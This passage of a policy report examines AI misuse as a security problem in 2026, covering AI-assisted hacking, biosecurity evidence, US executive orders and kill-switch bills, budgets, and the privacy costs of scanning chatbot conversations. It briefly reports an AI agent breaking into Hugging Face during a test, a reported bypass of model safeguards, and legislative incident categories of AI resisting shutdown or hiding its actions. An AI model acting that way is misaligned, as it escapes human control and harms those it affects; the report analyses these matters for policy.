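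Anthropic's published cases give a better idea of what attackers gain. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to test its malicious software against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. In another case, extortionists took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic had no control group, so its claims about uplift rest on its investigators' judgement. Still, it seems unlikely that one gang could have worked that fast by hand.

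These cases make several early claims about AI and hacking out of date. Agents now carry out most stages of a break-in, whereas people used to say that AI mainly helped criminals write more convincing emails. Anthropic says investigators can no longer treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state is behind it. In May 2025 the NCSC correctly predicted that most hacking groups would adapt commercial and open models rather than build their own. Its prediction that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 still holds only on a strict reading of "fully automated", because people still choose the targets and supervise the work.

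The attackers wanted money and secrets, as they had before AI. Among the break-ins Anthropic described, the closest to physical danger was one in which extortionists claimed they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

### More flaws found than fixed

Many people feared that AI would find more software flaws than defenders could handle. Anthropic shared this fear, and in April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them.

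Anthropic's Glasswing has found far more software flaws than maintainers have fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a review of Anthropic's public list of flaws by VulnCheck, a security company. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, about 4% were fixed. The true share may be higher if some maintainers made repairs without anyone updating the list. But many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who cannot speed up repairs enough to keep pace with AI-generated reports.

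By mid-November 2026, the number of software vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that attackers exploited about 1.4% of them, roughly the same share as before.

Although the percentage held steady, the number of exploited flaws about doubled. In 2026, 1.4% was about 1,400 flaws, while the same share of the 2025 total would have been fewer than 700. But the count of recorded flaws greatly exaggerates the danger, since almost 99% of them are not known to have been exploited. A warning that quotes only the 100,000 recorded flaws presents a measured capability as observed harm.

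Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a flaw that attackers exploited within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration of it. If AI shortens that interval and repairs don't get faster, each known flaw becomes more dangerous. The public evidence doesn't show whether the gap between finding flaws and fixing them will close.

### Which sceptical arguments survive

In 2024 Peppin and colleagues found no good evidence that language models helped attackers more than a search engine did. They were right about the evidence at the time, but computer-based studies from 2025 and 2026 have made the finding outdated. ITIF's broader reassurance about language models is even more outdated.

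Peppin and colleagues' argument about the whole chain has held up much better. They wrote that information is only an early stage of an attack, and that somebody must still make a dangerous agent and spread it. The laboratory trial supports this, because people with AI completed more of the individual steps but did not finish the core tasks more often. Their advice to pay attention to specialised biological tools also looks better now than it did in 2024, and Denmark's assessment supports it.

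Critics complained that the research was immature, and that is still partly true. Three of the four studies they reviewed used the same contractor, and all were small. The field now has a laboratory trial with 153 people and a preregistered analysis. But AI developers still run many of the tests of their own models, choose what to compare them with and decide which details to publish.

Other sceptics accept that misuse is a real problem but think it is premature to call it a security emergency. The cyber evidence from autumn 2026 mostly supports this view. If good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, governments can do most of what is needed through ordinary rules, budgets and technical advice. The argument is weaker for biology, where one successful attack could be far worse than any cyberattack so far. Some basic precautions, such as screening DNA orders, are also still voluntary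 in many places, though governments could require them without emergency powers.

### Where alarm runs ahead of the evidence and where it lags

Warnings about AI helping novices make biological weapons go further than the evidence supports. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes AI's effect on biological threats under the heading "A fundamental transformation". The laboratory trials with novices show some help but not a transformation, and they tested models that developers have since replaced several times. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, they would think a human-caused outbreak twice as likely. The 2025 trial suggests that a gain even half that size is unlikely, but it cannot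 rule one out for the models of late 2026.

Concern about misuse by trained scientists has probably lagged behind the risk. Both the Danish assessment and Anthropic's cases suggest that trained scientists gain more from AI than novices do, and that filters are worst at recognising them. The most important data on this group are missing, because there is no controlled laboratory trial with experienced biologists and the studies of their written plans come mainly from the companies that sell the models. TAB's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, a briefing from the German parliament's technology assessment office, says that nobody can reliably assess how the risk from people without specialist knowledge will change, and recommends continuous monitoring.

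Ordinary crime has received too little attention for the harm it already does. Besides break-ins, Anthropic found a company in China running more than 20 dating apps in which AI personas posed as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep the conversation going. This does not threaten national survival, but there is more direct evidence for it than for any of the biological dangers.

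The risk of a national cyber disaster is harder to judge. AI has become good enough at hacking that defenders are right to prepare for one, and the autumn's attacks reached government networks and critical infrastructure. But no public report describes a mass-casualty attack or a long national blackout caused by someone using AI. In October AI companies expected a catastrophe of this kind within six to twelve months, a forecast people can check by October 2027.

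The cyber evidence most lacks a reliable count of AI-enabled attacks. The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Sophos notes that investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, because the computer's records look the same either way, so the true number is probably higher than anyone can prove. A higher number would not show that AI-enabled attacks do more damage. To test whether they do, investigators would need to record the losses from each attack, how long it took and how the attacker got in, whether or not they found any trace of AI.

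## What has the security framing changed in agencies, laws and budgets?

Governments began to build institutions to deal with dangerous AI in late 2023, before anyone had published a controlled trial of uplift. Over the next three years, the United States and Britain shifted much of that work from broad safety to national security. Alarm about misuse is only one possible reason. Others are that a new American president disliked AI regulation, models became much better at hacking, and one leading developer quarrelled with the Pentagon.

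### From "safety" to "security"

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It covered workers, privacy and discrimination as well as weapons. But its firmest rule required anyone training the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, to tell the government how they were training them, how they were protecting them from theft and what safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

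Biden required these reports under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry for national defence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the order as risk management, and its contents do resemble ordinary regulation. But Congress had passed no law on AI safety, so Biden used an existing security law. In June 2026 another president used a security law for something much more drastic.

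Britain and the United States both announced an AI Safety Institute in the first week of November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Staff at both institutes tested new models with the developers' consent, sometimes before release, but neither institute could block a model.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025. On February 14 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and they set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child abuse images. The institute's work changed less than the new name suggests. It kept studying loss of control, which is not misuse, and in July it announced a £15 million research programme on keeping advanced AI under human control.

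Work on discrimination lost the most. The testers with the best access to unreleased models no longer treat it as a priority, though British regulators can still act under equality law if, for example, a bank's AI turns down loan applicants because of their ethnicity.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had pursued censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre's mission no longer included fairness, and he told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems for hidden flaws.

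The American renaming was therefore mainly deregulation. The security framing probably influenced which part of the institute survived, since an administration that disliked AI rules kept the testers and gave them subjects with obvious military and police value. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match the centre's new directives, and that the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations of models before release. The centre may also have survived because it was cheap and the companies found its tests useful.

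More developers signed agreements in May 2026. According to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre, developers often reduce or remove a model's safeguards before supplying it, so that testers can see what it could do for someone who got around them. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

### Executive Order 14409

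Officials became more willing to consider oversight after April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. In a May 8 newsletter, Uren (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was considering stricter oversight of American models, and urged it to watch and learn for a while before adopting inflexible rules.

The order that Trump signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was milder than the May reports suggested. Trump left the decision to cooperate with the companies and began by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The arrangement for new models works as follows:

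1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified set of tests, or benchmarks, for how well a model can hack.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which are organisations that get to use it early.
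5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the people who run important systems can strengthen them before attackers have similar tools.

The order's 30-day period comes before the early release to partners, though summaries often describe it as the period before release. The public may therefore have to wait longer.

Trump also stated that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasts this with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Trump's approach is voluntary but asks companies to hand over the model itself, whereas Biden required them to hand over information.

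Biden and Trump also measured danger differently. Biden's measure was the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which any developer can calculate in advance but which is only loosely related to what the model can do. Trump's was hacking ability, which is much closer to the actual danger, but only the government and the companies it briefs can see how officials measure it.

The benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. An article in Lawfare listed biological threats first among the shocks that might follow Mythos. It argued that training models for biological research will probably make them useful to criminals and hostile states, just as training them to write software gave them hacking skills. CAISI can still test for biological risks under its own agreements, but those risks do not trigger the early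 access that the order offers.

Mythos, which had shown a real capability, probably did more to bring about the order than the language of survival did. The security framing had more influence on which agency got the job. The Commerce Department already had a testing centre with agreements in place, but Trump gave the central decision to the NSA. This fits the Paris School's account, in which security agencies absorb a new subject through routine work, without anyone needing to declare an emergency.

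### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration required a licence anyway, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. On June 12 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Fable 5 became publicly available again on June 30.

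About a day before the letter, researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked the finding. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Trump's order did not prevent this, because its passage on licensing limits only how officials may read that one section. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the act's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. It is unsettled whether that includes letting a foreigner type questions to a model on an American server, since the software never leaves the country. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his legal authority.

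This is the clearest case of the security framing changing what a government could do. The Commerce Department has no general power to withdraw an unsafe AI model from sale, so Lutnick needed a national security reason to act. Floyd's definition of securitization requires measures that most reasonable people would consider exceptional, and switching off a commercial product worldwide by private letter would probably qualify.

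The government may have had other motives for the June letter. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models, and a senior Pentagon official had called Dario Amodei "a liar" on social media. Rasser accepts that some people will see the letter as retaliation, but says his argument does not depend on whether it was. He argues that even if the government's technical case was sound, there was no trusted process for checking the evidence and choosing a proportionate remedy.

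Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models, with purpose-built emergency powers and safeguards against industry influence. The usual objection is that companies would capture such an agency. He replies that the June episode already looked like capture, because one company's unchecked claim determined what happened to another company's product. That is a good reply to anyone who prefers the present arrangement, though a permanent agency would also give lobbyists a lasting target.

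The *Lawfare* article similarly warned that if officials do not prepare, a sudden jump in capability could leave them no choice but to crack down or accept whatever the model does to society. In June they cracked down, although ten days earlier Trump had signed an order meant to give them an option in between.

### The framework that the public cannot read

Trump gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they met the August 1 deadline. However, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Trump had required secrecy only for the benchmarks, but *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) notes that he had not required anyone to publish the rest.

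The companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what the threshold was or who the trusted partners were. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found on September 10 that the framework's text was still secret. On September 29 the White House announced another order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord. At the event the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

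The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* whether it would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute can test an unreleased American model only if the developer provides it.

Conner describes the system as licensing in practice. A company may decline to take part, but every developer saw in June how quickly the government could close a product by other means. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, likewise expects the process to influence how companies develop and use advanced AI. Neither side publishes its conversations, so it is hard to find out whether any company has joined out of fear.

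Secrecy weakens most of the usual checks on government:

- **Companies.** A small developer that wants to know whether its next model will qualify must ask the government, while larger rivals that attended the meetings may already know.
- **Outside experts.** The National Research Council could find the faults in the risk models of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) because Congress had asked it to examine them. No outside scientist can do that for a classified benchmark without an invitation.
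- **Congress.** Members can receive secret briefings but cannot debate the details in public.
- **Courts.** Trump stated that his order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A company therefore cannot sue to make officials follow it, although it can still challenge an action under another law, as Legion LegalTech did.

### Should security agencies test the models?

There are good reasons to involve the NSA. Its staff break into foreign computers, and they can compare what a model does with secret intelligence about the tools that hostile states already have, which comes close to measuring uplift. Some secrecy is also unavoidable. A realistic hacking test might use unrepaired flaws in real software, and publishing the test would reveal them to attackers. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless.

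A government can also coordinate defence better than any single company. The order set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to organise the search for software flaws and decide which to repair first. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports that role and calls on companies to strengthen their defences within months. The backlog from Project Glasswing shows why someone needs to set priorities.

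The NSA has divided interests because it also uses software flaws for spying, as the leaked tool behind WannaCry showed. If the agency gets early access to a model that finds new flaws, it has a reason to keep some for its own use. In *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, Richards and Arrington (2026) observe that people now view advanced AI systems as strategic national assets, not merely commercial software, and argue for independent oversight. Officials who value a model as an asset may also be slow to call it dangerous.

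Much of this conflict is avoidable. Exam boards keep next year's questions secret but publish the syllabus, pass mark and results. Similarly, the NSA could keep its test items secret while the government published a plain description of the threshold, the number of models tested and the rules for choosing partners. Attackers would learn little from this, and smaller companies would learn what they had to do. Biological and chemical tests could stay with CAISI, which already runs tests with evaluators from other agencies.

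### Three bills and three holders of the switch

In July 2026 Congress received two bills that would replace this improvised system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) quotes Lieu describing the problem as a model that has "gone rogue". The bill was therefore a response to a loss of control that involved no criminal or terrorist.

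The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, power to order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". Most of the listed incidents involve an AI system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. One category covers any unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. This could include misuse, since a developer would hardly intend a terrorist attack, but the secretary could act on that ground only after the deaths or damage had occurred.

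The bill also has practical gaps. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. The bill also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read strictly, this threshold would exempt a new model, which earned nothing the year before, although the secretary could revise the definition every year.

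A shutdown order would do little to stop many of the hackers of autumn 2026. Some used cheap open models, and a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. Others used illegally resold access to better models, which a company can cut off. The most useful provision against this second group requires companies to be able to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use.

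Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model to build in a kill switch, and the developer would decide when to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote, but Rand Paul objected, and one objection is enough to block such a request. Paul asked whether doctors would need kill switches in software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay.

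The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would put the Commerce Department in charge. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes duties that increase with a company's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, would have to publish a report on it. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and be audited every year. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed independent verifier with access to unredacted records.

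If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could restrict the model. "Catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For weapons, the definition covers only help that is "not otherwise publicly available". This is a legal version of the uplift test, and it would keep officials from restricting a model for repeating public information.

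| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can stop a model** | Secretary of Homeland Security | The developer | Secretary of Commerce |
| **When** | After a covered incident | When the company decides | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| **How long an order lasts** | No fixed limit | No government order | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final; renewable on a fresh finding |
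| **How a company can object** | Ask the secretary to reconsider, or go to court; asking does not pause the order | No government order to contest | Expedited hearing, where the government must justify the order, then the courts |
| **What the public sees** | Little, since company submissions are exempt from disclosure laws | Not specified in the reports of the bill | Redacted audits and a register of developers |
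| **Position in late November 2026** | In a House committee | Blocked in the Senate | Awaiting revised text |

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three that would directly limit a repeat of what happened in June. It would make the commerce secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A future secretary could still try to use export law by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from China.

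*A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026), published in *Lawfare*, compares the three bills. It welcomes the activity in Congress but warns that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. The bills illustrate the problem. Everyone involved wants dangerous models under control, but that aim does not settle whether a minister, a company or an auditor should decide, or what evidence the decision needs. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors do take a position on this, arguing that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

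Even so, the official who would write their rules has the title Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Their earlier proposal would have written CAISI into law, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Giving authority to a civilian department would open the process to public comment, which the NSA's benchmark does not go through, but Commerce would still need secret intelligence from the same security agencies.

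The Kill Switch Act would give DHS, whose risk analyses the National Research Council criticised, only 90 days to write the first rules. Lieu, elected House Democratic caucus chair in November, wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends in January. Both House bills face a dispute over state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding new duties on the subjects it covers. On November 19, Trahan's office proposed letting states keep stricter rules, but it had not published a revised text by the end of the month.

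### Has alarm raised spending?

Trump's June order included no new money, because only Congress can provide it. He told budget officials to check whether existing grant programmes had funds available for AI tools that detect software flaws. The table shows what the main programmes received or requested. The American figures are for fiscal years, which end on September 30. For CISA, biosecurity and defence, the 2026 column shows the White House's request, which is a better guide to its priorities than to final funding because Congress often changes the amounts.

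| Programme | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million | No comparable figure |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million (2024) | Up to $10 million |
| CISA | About $2.9 billion | About $2.4 billion requested |
| Biosecurity: drug and vaccine development, Project BioShield and the national stockpile | About $2.8 billion | About $2.1 billion requested |
| Pentagon AI | About $1.8 billion requested | $13.4 billion requested, including drones and other autonomous systems |

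On these figures, alarm about AI misuse has not raised protective spending in the United States. The White House proposed to cut the three biosecurity programmes by about 25% and CISA by about 17%, or roughly $500 million, which is about fifty times CAISI's whole allocation. AI misuse had little to do with the proposed CISA cut, since Republicans had accused the agency of helping to censor social media and the administration was shrinking much of the government. Still, talk of a growing threat did little to protect the agency that deals with it. Under the Kill Switch Act, CISA would also have to write rules for AI companies and check that they obeyed shutdown orders.

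Military spending has risen, though by less than the table suggests. The 2026 figure includes drones and uncrewed ships, which the Pentagon had mostly counted elsewhere, and only about $200 million of it was for AI and automation technology itself. Spending rose because the war in Ukraine had shown what cheap drones could do and because American planners were worried about China. These are security concerns, but they don't involve criminals or terrorists using chatbots.

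More military AI does not necessarily make anyone safer from misuse. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that people in the field of "AI safety" have borrowed the terms of safety engineering to support claims that nobody can verify. It also argues that many AI systems would be too unsafe for military use under the older engineering standards, and that weakening those standards endangers soldiers and civilians. This criticism suggests that the word "safety" was already being used loosely before the renamings of 2025.

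These sums are tiny beside the spending that followed September 11. CAISI's allocation is one five-thousandth of the $50 billion a year that the federal government had added to homeland security spending by 2009. CAISI and the British institute together receive roughly $100 million a year, or one five-hundredth of that increase. These comparisons leave out what companies spend on filters, testing and repairs, which does not appear in public budgets.

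The small numbers are little reassurance, however. Warnings about al-Qaeda did not lead to large budgets before 2001 either, and the money came only after the attack. A catastrophic misuse of AI could have the same effect, and officials would then probably build on existing agencies and legal powers.

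## What do measures against AI misuse cost in privacy, speech and research freedom?

AI companies already have some of the powers that a frightened government could extend after an attack. They scan conversations, ask certain customers for identity documents and train their models to refuse some questions. These measures affect everyone who uses a service, and almost none of those people want to hurt anybody. The harm these measures do depends largely on how often they go wrong for innocent users, and companies have published very little about that.

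### Scanning conversations and calling the police

In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it sometimes reports users to the police. *Helping people when they need it most*, a long post about mental health, said that when the company detected someone planning to harm others, a small team read the conversations and could ban the account. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might tell the police. It did not report people who talked about harming themselves, because it considered those conversations too private. The disclosure was in the middle of the post, and *Futurism* journalist Al-Sibai reported that people were incensed when they noticed it.

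OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process more fully:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, blocklists and other tools.
2. A trained reviewer reads each flagged conversation in context and dismisses it, bans the user or passes the case on.
3. Investigators assess the few most serious cases against structured criteria, and mental health experts help with difficult ones.
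4. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI limits what reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no appeal against a police referral. The system can catch people who discuss their plans openly, but not someone who runs a downloaded model at home, and it will probably miss a trained scientist who never mentions a weapon.

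This process became the subject of a political dispute after a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. OpenAI had banned her account the previous June. Her messages had referred to gun violence, and employees had discussed whether to alert the police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. They decided against it. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president for global policy wrote that reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). She added that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, no longer requiring a user to have discussed a target, a method and a time, and would now report the same account. OpenAI found the shooter's second account only after the police released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler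 Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

The software worked in this case, flagging the shooter eight months before the attack. People at OpenAI then decided not to report the account to the police, a decision critics now condemn. Whether it was a bad decision depends partly on how many other accounts OpenAI banned for similar messages, which it has not published. Reporting five accounts would have been easy, but reporting 5,000 would have given the police thousands of names with nothing to show which one mattered.

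Lawsuits followed, including one from the family of a 12-year-old girl whom the shooter had badly wounded, Global News reported. In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported. Being sued for not warning the police gives a company a strong reason to report more people.

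OpenAI made over 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so that is roughly one referral per million users or fewer. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so nobody outside the company can tell how many concerned real plots.

Police can also request user data from OpenAI. Under its policy for government agencies (OpenAI, 2025), the company releases such data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests in the first half of 2026, up from 309 in the previous six months. The company released data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025, according to an earlier OpenAI report, so it evidently does not accept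 every claim of an emergency.

### One hundred plotters among 100 million users

Suppose a chat service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are plotting an attack. Its software catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be an impressive detector. It flags

100 × 0.9 = 90 plotters and 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 innocent people.

Of the 100,090 people flagged, only 90 are plotters, or about 1 in 1,100. Plotters are so rare that the software is wrong about nearly everyone it flags, even though it classifies 99.9% of users correctly.

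Human review helps a great deal. The table is based on the assumption that each round of review forwards 90% of the plotters and 1% of the innocent people.

| | Plotters | Innocent people | Chance that a person in the group is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by software | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| After one review | 81 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |
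| After a second review | 73 | 10 | 7 in 8 |

At ten minutes a case, the first review would take about 16,700 hours, or eight people working full time for a year, which a large company can easily afford. But strangers would read the private conversations of 100,000 innocent people, and the yearly number could be much higher if the software ran again every month.

A company should therefore never send software flags straight to the police. Even after one careful review, officers would visit about twelve innocent people for every plotter. The second review looks excellent in the table only because its mistakes are assumed to be unrelated to those of the first. In practice, if one reviewer mistakes a novelist's murder scene for a real plot, another may well do the same. Each review also misses some plotters, and by the end 27 of the original 100 have escaped detection.

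Suppose that, with a single review, reviewers lowered their threshold after a tragedy and passed on 95% of plotters and 5% of innocent people. By the same arithmetic, the police would hear about four or five more plotters and about 4,000 more innocent people. Some readers will think that worthwhile if the police make a polite phone call, but it is much harder to defend if they send armed officers to someone in a mental health crisis.

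People may also change what they write. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell sharply after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. Users who tell a chatbot about violent thoughts have more to lose than people reading an encyclopedia, and some who might have accepted advice to seek help could stop mentioning the subject.

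### What Canada's bill would change

Within weeks of the shooting, Canadian ministers threatened to legislate. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thought they had drawn the wrong lesson. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he wanted companies to disclose their standards for alerting the police and to publish yearly totals. He feared that a low reporting threshold for chatbots would soon apply to email and stored documents too, since nearly everything people write now passes through some company. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged the government to regulate chatbots immediately. They cited the shooting and the millions of sexualised images that users had made with xAI's chatbot Grok without consent.

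The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on June 10. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission, which would have to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Its wording sets a lower threshold for notification than OpenAI's.

| | When the police would hear about a user | Force |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August 2025** | Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | OpenAI "may" refer the case |
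| **OpenAI, April 2026** | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even with no stated target, means or timing | OpenAI notifies the police |
| **Bill C-34** | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person | Guidelines from a regulator |

The Canadian standard leaves out the word "imminent", so a vague threat about next year could meet it, although the guidelines may turn out to be narrower.

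The bill contains protections. Companies would have no duty to search conversations for harmful content. The commission would have to take privacy and freedom of expression into account, and companies would have to tell it how many times they had notified the police. The public version of each company's report could include that number but not the circumstances of the notifications.

Two provisions weaken those protections. A chatbot would have to interrupt any user who expressed an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The rule is humane, but a company could hardly follow it without software that scans every message. The bill also exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not conversations with chatbots, so a person who confessed a violent fantasy to a friend in a private message would have more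 protection than one who confessed it to ChatGPT.

An article in the Epoch Times argues that companies facing unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will monitor and report too much. American banks, which risk fines if they fail to report suspicious transactions, offer some evidence for this. They and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in 2023. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, large banks said that investigators followed up on about 4% of their reports. Banks have their own reasons to complain about the rule, and an unused report may prove useful later, but the numbers are roughly what one would expect when banks face no penalty for reporting innocent customers.

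By July, Bill C-34 was at second reading, when members first debate a bill's principle, according to Parliament of Canada's *C-34* (2026). In October, the justice minister tabled Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement of the constitutional rights the bill affects, including freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government but not by private companies, so OpenAI can scan conversations without a warrant. If Congress passed a similar law forcing companies to scan, courts might treat them as agents of the police and hold them to the same limits.

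### Identity checks and cloud customers

Identity checks let a company give powerful tools to people it trusts without giving them to everyone. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued document before they can use its most advanced models in their own software. In February 2026, its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began giving verified security professionals fuller help with hacking tasks. Anthropic went further with Project Glasswing by choosing which organisations got access.

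These checks could stop casual criminals and make serious ones easier to trace, but they do little against the unauthorised resellers and returning customers that Anthropic found in its own cases.

Identity checks shut out honest users who lack the right documents or live in countries a company does not serve. Everyone else has to trust the company with a copy of a passport. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's systems and might have obtained identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to prove their age. Companies can reduce this danger by deleting each document after the check and keeping only a record that the check took place.

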